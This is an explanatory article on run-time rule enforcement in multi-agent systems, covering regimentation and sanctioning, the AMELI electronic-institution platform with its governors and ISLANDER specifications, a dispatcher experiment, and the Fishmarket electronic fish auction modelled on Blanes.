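# Run-time rule enforcement in agent societies: electronic institutions, Moise and JaCaMo

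## Why agent societies were given rules outside the agents

Run-time rule enforcement in agent societies is a branch of multi-agent systems research, the field of computer science that studies programs that act on their own and interact. It concerns software that stands between these programs and applies explicit rules to them while they run. Researchers have built such software since the late 1990s for settings such as electronic markets, negotiation and dispute resolution. It is needed because the operator of an electronic market can program the market, but other people program the buyers and sellers.

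### Agents that somebody else wrote

An agent is a program that acts without step-by-step instructions, responds to changes around it, takes initiative and can interact with other agents. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a similar definition in 1995, and it is still in use. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) starts from it in proposing how to govern the AI systems that now advise on and control buildings. Many agents in the older literature are BDI agents, whose programmers write down beliefs about the world, desires (the goals an agent may pursue) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). The agent chooses its actions based on these. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this explicit programming with agents that run on large language models, whose knowledge is stored in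 a trained network that nobody can easily read.

The contrast matters less to the operator of a shared system, because even if a BDI agent's own programmer can understand how it works, the operator never gets the code. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open when the internal design of its members is not public, the members need not share any idea of the common good, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, add that the operator does not know which agents will join, or when they will enter and leave. An open agent society is a system that agents from different parties may join and leave, and in which the operator cannot inspect the agents' inner workings.

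The phrase "open agent society" came out of ALFEBIITE, a European research project that brought computer scientists together with philosophers, cognitive scientists and lawyers. *The open agent society* (Pitt and Artikis, 2015) traces the phrase to two sources. The project took the assumption that agents share a language but no common objective or central controller from the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, and political requirements, among them accountability and the rule of law, from the philosopher Karl Popper. It also expected members to misbehave because of conflicting aims, incompetence or malice.

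One answer to misbehaviour is to write the rules into the agents. Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses developed a version of this called artificial social systems. In their model, a social law forbids an action in every state where a given condition holds. The designers fix the laws before the system starts, and each agent then plans freely among the remaining actions. If every agent obeys, the system stays within acceptable states and each agent can still reach its acceptable goals. This suits a fleet of mobile robots under one designer, but Artikis and Pitt object that the guarantee depends on universal obedience, which designers of an open system cannot assume. Making one trader's agent honest does not constrain another trader's agent, whose owner may profit from cheating. Rules written into program code are also hard to find when a regulation changes.

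So researchers moved the rules out of the agents and into something that all the agents had to use.

### Norms, roles and middleware

These rules are called norms, explicit statements of what an agent in a given role and situation must do (an obligation), may do (a permission) or must not do (a prohibition). A role is a named position, such as buyer or auctioneer, that an agent adopts along with its obligations, permissions and limits. Attaching norms to roles lets a designer write them before knowing which agents will join.

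Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, propose a small notation that shows how much a machine-readable norm has to contain. One of their norms forbids any agent in the seller role from bidding for a product. Another, from organ transplantation, obliges the allocator to assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its removal from the donor. The first needs only a role and an action, but the second also needs a triggering event and a deadline, so some component has to detect the event and track the time.

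Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot supplied much of the conceptual groundwork. In a 1993 chapter, which Logrippo (2007) quotes at length in *Normative Systems*, they proposed treating law, computer systems and many other organisations all as normative systems, meaning sets of interacting agents, human or artificial, whose behaviour is governed by norms. In a later chapter, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) argued that designers need a logic of obligation once they have to separate what ought to be the case from what is the case. Their example was the library regulations of Imperial College, which require this distinction because borrowers do return books late.

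Logrippo observes that in a firewall or an access-control policy, calling a behaviour forbidden simply means that it will not take place. Designers of agent societies inherited both this meaning and the legal one, in which a forbidden behaviour remains possible but has consequences.

The software that applies the norms is called normative middleware. Middleware is a layer of shared services, such as message delivery, on which application programs run. Normative middleware also holds explicit rules, interprets them at run time and applies them to whatever passes through it. Hübner, Kitio and colleagues (2009), in *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS*, state that agents have to respect the organisation whatever their architecture and whoever designed them. The middleware can meet this requirement only for actions that reach it, because it receives messages, or requests to operate on shared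 objects, and has no access to an agent's goals or plans.

### What software can prevent and what it can only detect

In an electronic auction house, for example, a buyer agent may bid while a lot is open. If an agent in the seller role tries to bid, or the buyer bids after the lot has closed, the middleware checks the message against the rules and doesn't deliver it because they don't permit it. The invalid bid therefore has no effect on the auction.

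The buyer then makes a valid bid and wins. When the agent in the role of auctioneer announces "sold", the announcement counts as a contract between buyer and seller. The same word from any other agent would have no effect. The middleware can record that the buyer now owes the price. But if the buyer sends nothing further, the middleware has no message to refuse. It can wait until the payment is due and react if it has not arrived.

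| Rule | What reaches the middleware after a breach | What the middleware can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only buyers may bid | A bid from a seller | Refuse the bid |
| Bids must arrive while the lot is open | A late bid | Refuse the bid |
| The winner must pay by a deadline | Nothing | Record the violation and react |
| Bidders must not fix prices in private | Nothing, if they talk elsewhere | Look for indirect signs in the bids |

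Regimentation means making a violation impossible, as with the refused bids. Sanctioning means letting a violation happen, detecting it and attaching a consequence, as with the unpaid debt. Enforcement covers both, although some authors use the word only for sanctioning. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) set out the distinction for electronic institutions in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* and credit the idea of regimentation to Jones and Sergot's 1993 chapter.

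An obligation to pay is logically equivalent to a prohibition on not paying, but middleware cannot enforce it by blocking an act, because the violation is a failure to act. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) gives a related result. It defines a guard as a function that takes the history of a system so far and returns the next states that the system may enter. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it excludes every course of events that breaks the norm and none that complies. The paper proves that a guard able to look far enough ahead can perfectly enforce any safety norm, meaning a norm that some bad thing never happens. A guard cannot perfectly enforce an obligation to pay that has no deadline. If it lets the buyer postpone payment at each step, the buyer may never pay, even though no single step is the violation. If it requires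 payment at once, it excludes buyers who would have paid later.

A deadline removes that difficulty because the breach then occurs at a definite moment, but a practical difficulty remains. The guard in the proof selects among all possible next states of the system, including those that only the buyer can bring about. Real middleware cannot make the buyer pay. It can refuse all the buyer's other messages until the money arrives, but the buyer can still leave without paying.

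Designers can shift the boundary by changing the transaction. A web shop regiments payment by shipping only after the customer has authorised a card payment. An auction house that collects a deposit at the door can use it to settle the debt itself. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, describes an intermediate method in which the system allows an action, checks a condition later and undoes the action if the condition fails, as a database rolls back a faulty update. For the auction, this would mean cancelling the sale and offering the lot again. Each of these methods requires the operator to control the goods, the deposit or the record of the sale. Some norms give the operator no such control, and the paper's example of one that nobody can regiment is returning a library book within two weeks.

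### Why designers leave some rules breakable

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum give two reasons not to regiment every norm that can be regimented, even though regimentation gives the stronger guarantee. First, regimentation can make a system slow and inconvenient for everybody. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries this way by making the courier wait while the addressee opens and approves each parcel. Second, violations can be useful. They compare a chess program that accepts only legal moves with a game under a referee who spots and punishes every illegal one. The substantive rules are identical, but in the refereed game a player's clean record is informative, and a tournament could use it to decide whom to admit. Regimentation also requires the designer to foresee every admissible move in every situation. These arguments rest on examples rather than measurements, and their weight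 varies with the application. Fornara and colleagues think that electronic markets may need full regimentation while conflict resolution may not.

Sanctioning, for its part, needs machinery. Besides the norm itself, the institution needs a check norm, which states who looks for violations and when, and a reaction norm, which states what follows. In an example that Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum adapt from Spanish transplant policy, the norm forbids the use of racial data in allocating organs, the check norm orders random inspections every two months, and the reaction norm fines the hospital. But an inspector can also break a rule, by failing to inspect or failing to fine, and then the enforcement norms themselves need enforcing. The authors put this in a formula:

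Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the set of norms. Implementing S means removing the norms that the system regiments and adding enforcement norms for the rest. This produces another set of norms, so the procedure must be repeated until the last layer is regimented or the designer accepts that its violations go unpunished. Human institutions have several such layers, with courts above police and higher courts above those. According to the paper, one layer is enough in software because the designer also programs the enforcer. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this would no longer hold if an institution hired outside agents to enforce its norms.

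Detection varies in difficulty from norm to norm. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sort norms by how easily a machine can verify them:

- Some checks are cheap enough to run every time, such as whether a user has the access rights for an operation.
- Others become cheap with an extra data structure. To check that every buyer has bid at least once before leaving, the platform can keep a flag for each buyer and avoid searching the logs.
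- Some cost too much to run continuously, so the system runs them at quiet hours, on a schedule or at random.
- Others need knowledge that the system lacks, such as whether a police record is factually correct, and have to go to a human or another agent.
- A last group concerns events that the system cannot observe, such as an agent's private reasoning or a hidden message between auctioneers. The only recourse is to find something observable that goes along with them.

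A sanction may fail even when the violation is detected. An institution can restrict what an agent does next, through a ban or a fine, or act on the agent's behalf, by drawing on a deposit or lowering its reputation score. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre use game theory to describe the aim as making violation irrational, whereas regimentation would make it impossible. This requires some knowledge of what the agent values, since a fine hurts an agent with a limited budget and a ban hurts one that needs to come back. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum point out that human institutions know fairly well how people react to punishment, but agents from different developers don't react in such regular ways. An agent that can reason about norms may treat the fine as another cost and violate the norm whenever the gain is larger.

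Because of this weakness, Ghoroghi prefers prevention wherever an agent's decision has to pass through a physical device. Ghoroghi proposes placing an independent checking system between a building's agents and its heating or power controls, so that forbidden commands do not execute. The proposal is a research agenda with no working system yet, and Ghoroghi acknowledges that the checker would itself make mistakes and need auditing.

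### Institutions and organisations

The platforms that put these ideas into practice descend from two traditions, electronic institutions and organisations. An electronic institution is a machine-readable set of roles, dialogues and norms within which agents interact only by admissible messages. An organisation, as Hübner and colleagues define it, is a pattern of cooperation among agents for some purpose. It also has roles, along with goals that its members are supposed to reach together. Fornara and colleagues say that an institution concerns what can be done and an organisation concerns who does it. They relate this difference to an older disagreement in the social sciences, in which Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom took institutions to be conventions, while Herbert Simon took them to be organisations with their rules and procedures.

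An auction house is a clear example of an institution. Its buyers have no common aim, and it does its job if every sale follows the rules, even on a day when nobody buys. A research laboratory is an organisation, and it fails if the research does not get done, even if everyone follows the rules. The middleware for an organisation therefore has to track which agent has committed to which goal, as well as check individual actions. Organisations also use both methods of enforcement. In an example from Hübner and colleagues, a master's student in a laboratory needs a username to use the computers and should finish a thesis in two years. The login system regiments the first rule but cannot make the student meet the second.

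In practice, organisations and institutions overlap. Organisations have internal rules, institutions need staff, and people tend to use one name for a set of rules, the software that runs it and the firm that owns the software.

### Four questions for each platform

The platforms differ in where they place the middleware. AMELI, for instance, gives every agent a "governor" through which its messages pass, while later systems put the rules into organisational artifacts, shared objects that the agents operate on. Four questions make such designs comparable:

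1. Where does the software intercept an action? An agent that can act by another route escapes the rules.
2. Which rules can an agent break? Designers often regiment some norms and leave others open to violation.
3. Who reacts to a violation? It may be the middleware, a special enforcing agent, the other members or a human operator, and in some systems nobody does.
4. What did the researchers measure? A working prototype shows that a mechanism can run, which is weaker evidence than a trial with agents that had something to gain by cheating.

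## AMELI: a governor for every agent

AMELI is a platform for running electronic institutions. It routes every agent's messages through a governor and delivers only those that the institution's rules allow. A group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona built it after working on Fishmarket, an electronic version of Spanish fish auctions. *AMELI*, a 2004 paper by Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, presented the platform as infrastructure for open agent societies.

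A designer specifies an institution in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, which exports it as an XML file that AMELI interprets while the institution runs. AMELI has no built-in rules about auctions or any other business, so the same software can run many different institutions, and an operator changes the rules by loading a new file. Agents can have any internal design, as long as they can open a communication channel to their governors.

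### Specifying an institution in ISLANDER

In an ISLANDER institution every action is an illocution, a message that counts as an act such as bidding, accepting or promising. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, write an illocution as

ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)

where ι is the kind of act (declare, request or promise), φ is its content and t is the time. Physical acts need messages to stand for them. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, a 2012 paper that gives the approach a formal definition, compare this with correspondence chess, where a posted note of a move has the same effect on the game as moving the piece. The choice makes checking simple, because the middleware has only messages to look at. Arcos and colleagues accept the corresponding limit, that the institution disregards agreements and misconduct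 that happen outside it.

The designer starts with a vocabulary and a list of roles. Only the institution's own staff agents may take internal roles, such as auctioneer. External roles, such as buyer, are open to agents that other people wrote. The designer can also bar an agent from holding two particular roles at the same time, or give one role authority over another.

The next step is to draw the scenes. A scene is one regulated conversation, and ISLANDER represents it as a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Its formal definition lists:

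- the roles that take part and the language they use;
- the set of states W, with an initial state w0 and a set of final states Wf;
- for each role r, the states at which an agent in that role may enter and the states at which it may leave;
- the directed arcs between states, each with a label that is either a timeout or a template for an illocution, possibly with constraints;
- for each role r, two numbers, min(r) and Max(r), for the fewest and the most agents that can play it.

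The scene cannot start until it has the minimum number of agents in each role. After that, only a valid illocution or a timeout can change its state. In the Dutch auction that d'Inverno and colleagues use as an example, the auctioneer calls falling prices until somebody bids. The scene's five states are the start, bidding, price call, winner declaration and end. If nobody speaks for a set time during bidding, the scene moves to the price call, where the auctioneer either names a new price or ends the auction. Buyers can enter only at the start and leave only at the end.

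Constraints make the rules depend on what has already happened. AMELI stores the values from every accepted message, and a constraint can refer to them. In an English auction, for example, a constraint can require each bid to exceed the previous one.

A larger graph called the performative structure links the scenes and fixes how agents in each role may move between them. Esteva and colleagues illustrate it with a double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers for the same commodity. Traders come in through an entry scene and go to a meeting room, where a trade manager collects their requests to buy and sell. When enough traders want the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room for it. A trader who moves there changes role to buyer or seller. There is only one meeting room, but many trade rooms can run at once from the same specification.

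Agents move between scenes through transitions. An "or" transition lets an agent choose among the next scenes, while an "and" transition makes agents wait for one another before they continue into several scenes in parallel. The arc leaving a transition determines whether the agent joins one, some or all of the running copies of the next scene, or whether AMELI creates a new one.

Finally, the designer writes norms for acts that create duties. An ISLANDER norm has the form "if these illocutions have been uttered and these conditions hold, and those other illocutions have not been uttered, then this obligation holds". An obligation is always a duty to utter a particular illocution in a particular scene. For instance, accepting an offer in the trade room creates a duty to pay, and the payment must also be a message.

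Before the institution opens, ISLANDER runs four kinds of check on the specification:

- Integrity: every element that the specification refers to exists.
- Liveness: no agent can get stuck in the performative structure, and from each scene agents can always reach the exit.
- Protocol correctness: within each scene, every state is reachable from the initial state and can lead to a final one.
- Correctness of norms: an agent that acquires an obligation can reach the scene where it has to discharge it.

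These checks catch mistakes that would otherwise trap honest agents. In an example from d'Inverno and colleagues, a designer specifies where buyers may leave a scene but forgets to do the same for the auctioneer, who can then never leave. The checks cannot predict what agents will choose to do, such as whether an agent that can reach the payment scene will actually pay. To study behaviour, designers can simulate populations of agents in a companion tool, SIMDEI. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) also explored model checking, an automated search through a system's possible runs for one that violates a stated property.

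### Four kinds of internal agent

AMELI is itself a multi-agent system. Esteva and colleagues divide its work among four kinds of internal agent, and the number of each depends on the institution. The last column of the table applies their rules to an invented market with three transitions and 80 traders in ten trade rooms. The market also has 11 trade managers, one for each trade room and one for the meeting room.

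| Internal agent | Task | How many | In the example market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | Starts the institution, admits agents, creates new scenes | One per institution | 1 |
| Transition manager | Controls movement through a transition | One per transition | 3 |
| Scene manager | Runs one copy of a scene and checks its messages | One per running scene | 13 |
| Governor | Mediates for one participant and tracks its obligations | One per participating agent | 91 |

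The 13 running scenes are the ten trade rooms, the meeting room, and the entry and exit scenes. The 91 governors serve the traders and the trade managers, since a trade manager also takes part in scenes. The general formula is

internal agents = 1 + transitions + running scenes + participants

which gives 108 for this market. If the number of traders doubles and they use the same rooms, the total rises to 188. Ten more trade rooms, each with its own trade manager, would add 20. An agent that is active in several scenes still needs only one governor, which holds a separate conversation with it for each scene. When a scene ends, AMELI no longer needs its manager.

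Participants can communicate only with their own governors. The governors form a public layer, and the institution manager, scene managers and transition managers form a private layer that no outside agent can contact. A hostile trader therefore cannot directly send a scene manager a false report about the state of the auction. Everyone must still trust whoever runs the internal agents. d'Inverno and colleagues recommend electronic institutions for auctions and similar markets partly because wrongdoing there is costly and a trustworthy third party is valuable. They also sketch a peer-to-peer version in which each agent carries the institutional software as a plug-in.

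### The path of one message

Suppose that a buyer in a trade room submits a demand, which consists of a number of units and a price. In the 2004 design, the message takes the following path:

1. The buyer's program sends its governor a request to utter the illocution, naming the conversation it belongs to.
2. The governor acknowledges the request, refuses it as incorrect, or replies that it cannot interpret it. Until AMELI processes the request, the buyer can still cancel it.
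3. The governor forwards the illocution to the scene manager.
4. The scene manager compares the illocution with the arcs that leave the current state. It is valid if it matches the template on one of them and satisfies that arc's constraints.
5. If it is valid, the scene manager updates the state, stores the new values and sends the illocution to the governors of the recipients. They pass it to their agents, and the buyer's governor reports success.
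6. If it is invalid, the governor reports a failure and gives the reason. The recipients get nothing, and the auction continues as if the buyer had not spoken.

Esteva and colleagues show one such refusal in a trade room with a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers. A buyer named BIGWire submitted a demand for 0 units at 18 EUR. BIGWire had the right role and was in the right scene, but the demand broke a constraint in the specification, presumably one on the quantity. The scene manager judged the demand invalid, and BIGWire's governor reported the failure. The example shows that AMELI can regiment the content of a message as well as its sender and timing, but it doesn't test the mechanism against agents trying to cheat.

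The refusal also appears in AMELI's monitoring tool, which displays inadmissible attempts alongside accepted messages, timeouts and movements. Arcos and colleagues expected operators to use this record to document fraud, and owners to use it to check what their agents had done. AMELI blocks and records attempted violations, but people decide whether to take any further action.

Movement works similarly. To leave a scene, an agent asks its governor for a particular transition, and the governor checks that the performative structure allows it for the agent's role. The scene manager then holds the request until the scene reaches a state where that role may leave, and lets the agent go only if enough others remain.

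Mediation more than doubles the number of messages. Sending an illocution to k recipients takes k messages directly but 2k + 5 through AMELI, or 13 for four recipients. Two messages carry the illocution to the scene manager, k go to the recipients' governors, k go from the governors to their agents, and three acknowledge the request and report the outcome to the sender. All of a scene's illocutions also pass through one scene manager, so a crowded auction strains the design more than many small ones. To handle growth, Esteva and colleagues let operators distribute AMELI's internal agents over several machines.

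*Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* (Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, 2010) places the check closer to the sender. Each governor keeps a copy of the institution's evolving state, applies the rules itself and passes on only the illocutions that comply. This saves the scene manager work, because invalid messages never reach it. But the governors' copies have to agree. If two buyers accept the same lot at nearly the same moment, each governor may find its own agent's message valid, and some component still has to put the two messages in order. In 2012, d'Inverno and colleagues again have the scene manager process utterances, with governors taking part in most operations. In every version, an agent's messages reach the others only through its governor.

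### A formal definition of a valid utterance

d'Inverno and colleagues define the whole system in Z, a notation based on set theory that software engineers use to specify programs precisely. They list 15 operations that any implementation must provide. Agents trigger six of them, including asking for admission, speaking and choosing where to go next. The infrastructure triggers the other nine, such as creating a scene or applying a timeout.

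The central operation is processing an utterance. In their Dutch auction, the arc for a bid has three parts:

- a template: any bidder may send the auctioneer a bid for the current good at the current price;
- a constraint: bidder's credit ≥ current price;
- an update: bidder's credit = bidder's credit − current price.

The auctioneer, John Smith, has called 10 EUR for a lot of cod, and John Doe bids. The infrastructure takes the template from each arc that leaves the current state and fills in the values that the conversation has already fixed. The template for a bid now permits only "cod, 10 EUR", addressed to John Smith. John Doe's message must match exactly one of these templates, and any other result is an error. If it does, the infrastructure records him as the bidder and tests the constraint that his credit is at least 10 EUR. If the constraint holds, the auction moves to its next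 state and his credit falls by 10 EUR. Otherwise the infrastructure restores the earlier record, leaves the auction in its current state and returns an error.

The same procedure can refuse a bid for two reasons. A bid of 9 EUR matches no template, while a bid of 10 EUR from someone with 8 EUR of credit matches the template but fails the constraint.

This definition gives programmers an exact standard for what AMELI should do, but it is not a proof that AMELI always does it. Nor can anyone yet check automatically that an institution built with the tools meets the standard. d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that ISLANDER tests only some of the required properties and that its developers must program each test separately. They also had no automatic translation between ISLANDER's XML files and Z, so they work through an example by hand, confirming that every role that can enter the Dutch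 auction can reach a state from which it can leave.

### How an obligation starts and ends

A duty to pay arises in one exchange and may end much later, possibly in another scene. In AMELI, the governors handle such duties. Each governor contains a rule engine, a program that stores facts and fires a rule whenever the facts satisfy that rule's conditions. The facts are the illocutions that the governor's agent has uttered or received.

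Suppose that BIGWire, after its failed demand, accepts a seller's offer at a total price of 180 EUR. In simplified notation, the norm for this case is

done(accept(buyer, seller, total)) ∧ ¬done(pay(buyer, seller, total)) → obliged(buyer, pay(buyer, seller, total))

where "done" means that somebody has uttered the illocution, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The obligation holds as long as the buyer has accepted and has not paid. The governor does not evaluate this formula as a whole. It splits the norm into an activation rule and a fulfilment rule:

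- Activation: if the buyer has accepted an offer, add the obligation to pay and add a fulfilment rule for this purchase.
- Fulfilment: if the buyer has paid, remove the obligation and delete this fulfilment rule.

At the start, the governor holds only the activation rule. When BIGWire accepts, that rule fires and creates a fulfilment rule containing the actual names and the amount, 180 EUR. A payment of 150 EUR, or a payment to a different seller, would not match it. Once BIGWire utters the correct payment, the governor removes the obligation and deletes the fulfilment rule. If BIGWire accepts two offers, it has two obligations, each with its own fulfilment rule, and can discharge them in either order. The governor notifies its agent whenever an obligation begins or ends, and the agent can ask for a list of pending obligations.

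### Obligations that nobody fulfils

The two rules cover a buyer who owes payment and a buyer who has paid, but not a buyer who never pays. Esteva and colleagues describe no deadline after which a pending obligation becomes a violation, and no fine, ban or loss of reputation as a penalty. Some papers from 2026 nevertheless credit AMELI with sanctioning agents. Esteva and colleagues do state in the 2004 paper that institutions establish the consequences of actions, but the consequences they go on to describe are changes of state and new obligations.

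A designer can still make non-payment difficult through the parts of the specification that AMELI does regiment, such as the exits from scenes. Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, explain that an agent's right to join or leave a scene may depend on its commitments as well as its role. Arcos and colleagues accordingly add conditions, absent from the 2004 definition, to the arcs of the performative structure. Trescak, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012), in *Execution Infrastructure for Normative Virtual Environments*, use such a rule in an auction house that runs on AMELI, where the winner cannot leave the auction room before paying. Like a ban, this rule puts pressure only on a buyer that has other business in the institution.

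Another way is to take the money automatically. In the Dutch auction of d'Inverno and colleagues, the infrastructure deducts the price from the buyer's credit as part of accepting the bid, so the buyer has no chance to default. As with a deposit, this works only if the credit represents money the auction house holds or can collect.

The designer could also add a timeout to a payment scene, so that after a period of silence the scene moves to a state where the auctioneer offers the lot again. AMELI would carry this out like any other timeout. But the designer would have to define the reaction in the scene, because the norm itself cannot include one.

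d'Inverno and colleagues regard enforcement as something that others can add. Their model neither prescribes a way of dealing with violations nor rules one out, and they mention proposals that would extend it with explicit norms and agents whose role is to enforce them. Part of the motivation for such extensions is the objection that an agent unable to disobey has lost its autonomy. They also set a limit on the whole approach, which in their view does not suit agents that are unable or unwilling to comply with any regulation. Arcos and colleagues similarly claim to handle only a restricted kind of openness, in which participants accept a common set of conventions.

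### When an agent does nothing

AMELI cannot compel even the institution's own staff agents to act. Ceballos and colleagues report that the tools could not force an agent to act or move to another scene, and could not terminate an agent. If a scene needs a staff agent and all of them are busy elsewhere, the scene stalls. This can happen even when every participant obeys the rules and ISLANDER has found no fault in the specification, because ISLANDER's liveness check establishes only that a path to the exit exists, not that the required agents will turn up.

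Ceballos and colleagues proposed a dispatcher, an additional internal agent that keeps track of who is available, invites them into stalled scenes and creates new agents if necessary. They tested it on a system for auditing an information repository. When the system found an error in a record, it opened a correction scene that needed an expert and the record's author. Software agents stood in for these people, and the same type of agent could play either role. The researchers fed in 50 records under each of three conditions:

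| Condition | Time between new records | Maximum user agents | Most scenes stalled at once | Average scene duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 40 s | 10 | 2 | 30 s |
| High demand | 10 s | 10 | 7 | 61 s |
| Critical | 10 s | 5 | 10 | 197 s |

With ten user agents, the dispatcher handled the higher demand, although scenes took twice as long. With five, the system stopped after about twelve successful audits. All five agents had become experts, each waiting in a scene for an author, and no agent was left to play that role. The dispatcher kept waiting for one of them to leave. The scenes ended only through a 200-second timeout, which explains the average of 197 seconds.

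The researchers had written all the agents in this experiment, and the agents were cooperative, so the deadlock came from the allocation of roles and not from bad faith. The researchers concluded that they should have reserved places for authors. Operators therefore cannot assume that checking every message ensures the institution gets its work done. An outside agent could deliberately cause a similar deadlock by taking a role that a scene needs and then staying silent, unless the designer has included a timeout.

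### What researchers measured

Esteva and colleagues list scalability among the requirements for an institution's infrastructure, and argue that AMELI meets it because it can run on several machines. They report no response times, message volumes or maximum number of agents. Their evidence is a monitored run of the double auction, which shows that AMELI could interpret a specification, admit agents, run scenes and refuse an invalid demand.

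In the experiment by Ceballos and colleagues, the delays came mostly from agents waiting for one another, so the results are better evidence about the dispatcher than about AMELI. Trescak and colleagues came closer to a load test. They built VIXEE, which connects AMELI to three-dimensional virtual worlds so that people can take part through avatars. When a person's avatar raises its hand in the auction room, for example, VIXEE translates the gesture into a bid and sends it to AMELI for approval. The person would notice a slow reply, so the researchers measured response times with up to 500 agents.

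The researchers divided each response time into three intervals. The first ran from the arrival of an action from the virtual world until VIXEE sent the corresponding message to AMELI, the second was the wait for AMELI's reply, and the third was the return of the result to the virtual world. This separated the time spent checking the rules from the time spent translating gestures and updating the display. They simulated both people and software agents and repeated the test ten times.

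The simulated participants followed fixed plans of typical auction-house actions, such as entering and asking for the list of items on sale. The test therefore measures how long ordinary users wait when the institution is busy. It does not cover agents that flood their governors with invalid bids, occupy roles without acting or leave debts unpaid.

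## Fish auctions and public procurement: institutions tied to real markets

Before building AMELI, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute copied a working market. The institute once had its offices in Blanes, a Catalan fishing port whose auction house sells the local fleet's catch. Pablo Noriega studied this auction for his doctoral thesis, completed in 1997, and designed an electronic version called Fishmarket. Fishmarket led to MASFIT, a system that let software agents bid alongside people in real fish auctions. Because these bids can result in actual sales, someone has to be responsible for what each agent does.

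### The auction at Blanes

*Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1999) describes the Dutch auction used to sell fish in Blanes. A display board shows a price for a lot of boxes, and the price drops every second until a buyer presses the button on an infrared remote control. That buyer pays the price on the board and chooses how many boxes to take. The auction house then offers the remaining boxes again, starting 20% above the sale price. Buyers who wait for a lower price risk losing the lot to someone else.

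The fishermen's guild, which runs the house, commissioned this equipment in 1990 from AUTEC, a firm in nearby Girona. The equipment itself applies the rules that Noriega calls structural, while those he calls discretional depend on the staff or on the goodwill of buyers and sellers.

| Rule | How the house upholds it | Can anyone break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wins a tied bid | The system detects the tie and restarts the lot 20% higher | No |
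| Buyers must stay within their credit | The system switches off the buyer's remote control | No, but the auctioneer can extend the credit |
| Each lot must be of one quality | Staff inspect and tag each box, the auctioneer can split a lot, and buyers can return a bad one | Yes, at a cost in time and reputation |
| Fishermen must sell only through the house | The house leaves this to the tax authorities | Yes |

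The house has good reason to stop buyers from overspending, because it guarantees the fishermen payment for every box it sells. But a buyer without credit may be willing to pay the most. If such a buyer asks in time, the auctioneer can check with the accounting staff, extend the credit and auction the lot again by voice. A fully automatic rule would protect the house, but the fisherman might not get the best price. Noriega concludes that replacing discretion with automatic rules is not necessarily an improvement. For instance, a machine could time the pause between lots, but a good auctioneer adjusts it to the buyers' mood.

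The last rule in the table is the weakest. A fisherman who sells privately avoids a 2% commission and 14% tax, and is most tempted when few buyers turn up, since the house sets no minimum price. No equipment in the auction hall can detect a sale on the quay.

### Fishmarket and its interagents

Fishmarket replaced the auction house's staff with programs, including an auctioneer, a market boss and separate agents to admit buyers and sellers. Outside buyers and sellers could be people or software of any design. Each received a program modelled on the Blanes remote control. This program was their only channel to the market, and it passed on only the messages that the rules allowed at that moment. Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar call these programs interagents in *To Bid or not To Bid* and explain that the institution owns them but outside agents use them. AMELI's governors later did the same job.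 In the version of Fishmarket that Noriega describes, the interagent ran on the participant's own computer, which would have made tampering easier than if it had run on the market's machines.

Moving the auction onto a network made it harder to treat buyers equally. In the hall everybody sees the price change at the same moment, but network messages arrive at different times. A buyer with a slow connection could lose a lot despite bidding at a higher price. Another could deliberately hold back to see whether anyone else bid. Fishmarket dealt with these problems in four steps:

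1. Each interface receives the falling prices and sends any bid back with its price and a time stamp.
2. When the first bid arrives, the auctioneer notifies every interface, and each must acknowledge the notice.
3. The network delivers each sender's messages in order, so any bid that an interface sent before its acknowledgement also arrives before it.
4. Once all the acknowledgements are in, the auctioneer awards the lot to the highest bid, even if that bid arrived late.

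If two buyers bid the same price, the auctioneer declares a tie and restarts the lot at a higher price, as in Blanes. This usually breaks a tie between people, because they are unlikely to press their buttons at the same moment again. But Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, points out that two software agents may have strategies that produce the same bid, and then the auction can deadlock.

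Fishmarket therefore limits the number of ties. In a tournament that Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar describe, the price fell by 50 euros every half second, a tie restarted the lot 25% higher, and the auctioneer allowed three restarts. If two identical agents both bid at 2,000 euros, the auctioneer restarts at 2,500, and five seconds later the price is back at 2,000 and they tie again. At the fourth tie, the auctioneer chooses one of them at random.

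The same procedure deals with buyers who bid more than they have. Whereas the Blanes equipment switches off their remote controls, Fishmarket accepts the message and punishes the buyer. In simplified form, for a bid at price p from a buyer with credit C and a sanction factor s, the rule is

- if C ≥ p, the buyer gets the lot and pays p;
- if p > C ≥ s × p, the buyer pays a fine of s × p and the auctioneer restarts the lot;
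- if C < s × p, the auctioneer expels the buyer and restarts the lot.

The tournament set s at 0.25, so a buyer with 1,000 euros who bid 2,000 would lose 500. A buyer with 400 who made the same bid could not pay the fine and would have to leave. Fishmarket therefore already combined regimentation with sanctioning, but the penalties were built into the auction procedure. A tournament organiser could change the size of the fine but could not attach a penalty to another norm without reprogramming the auction.

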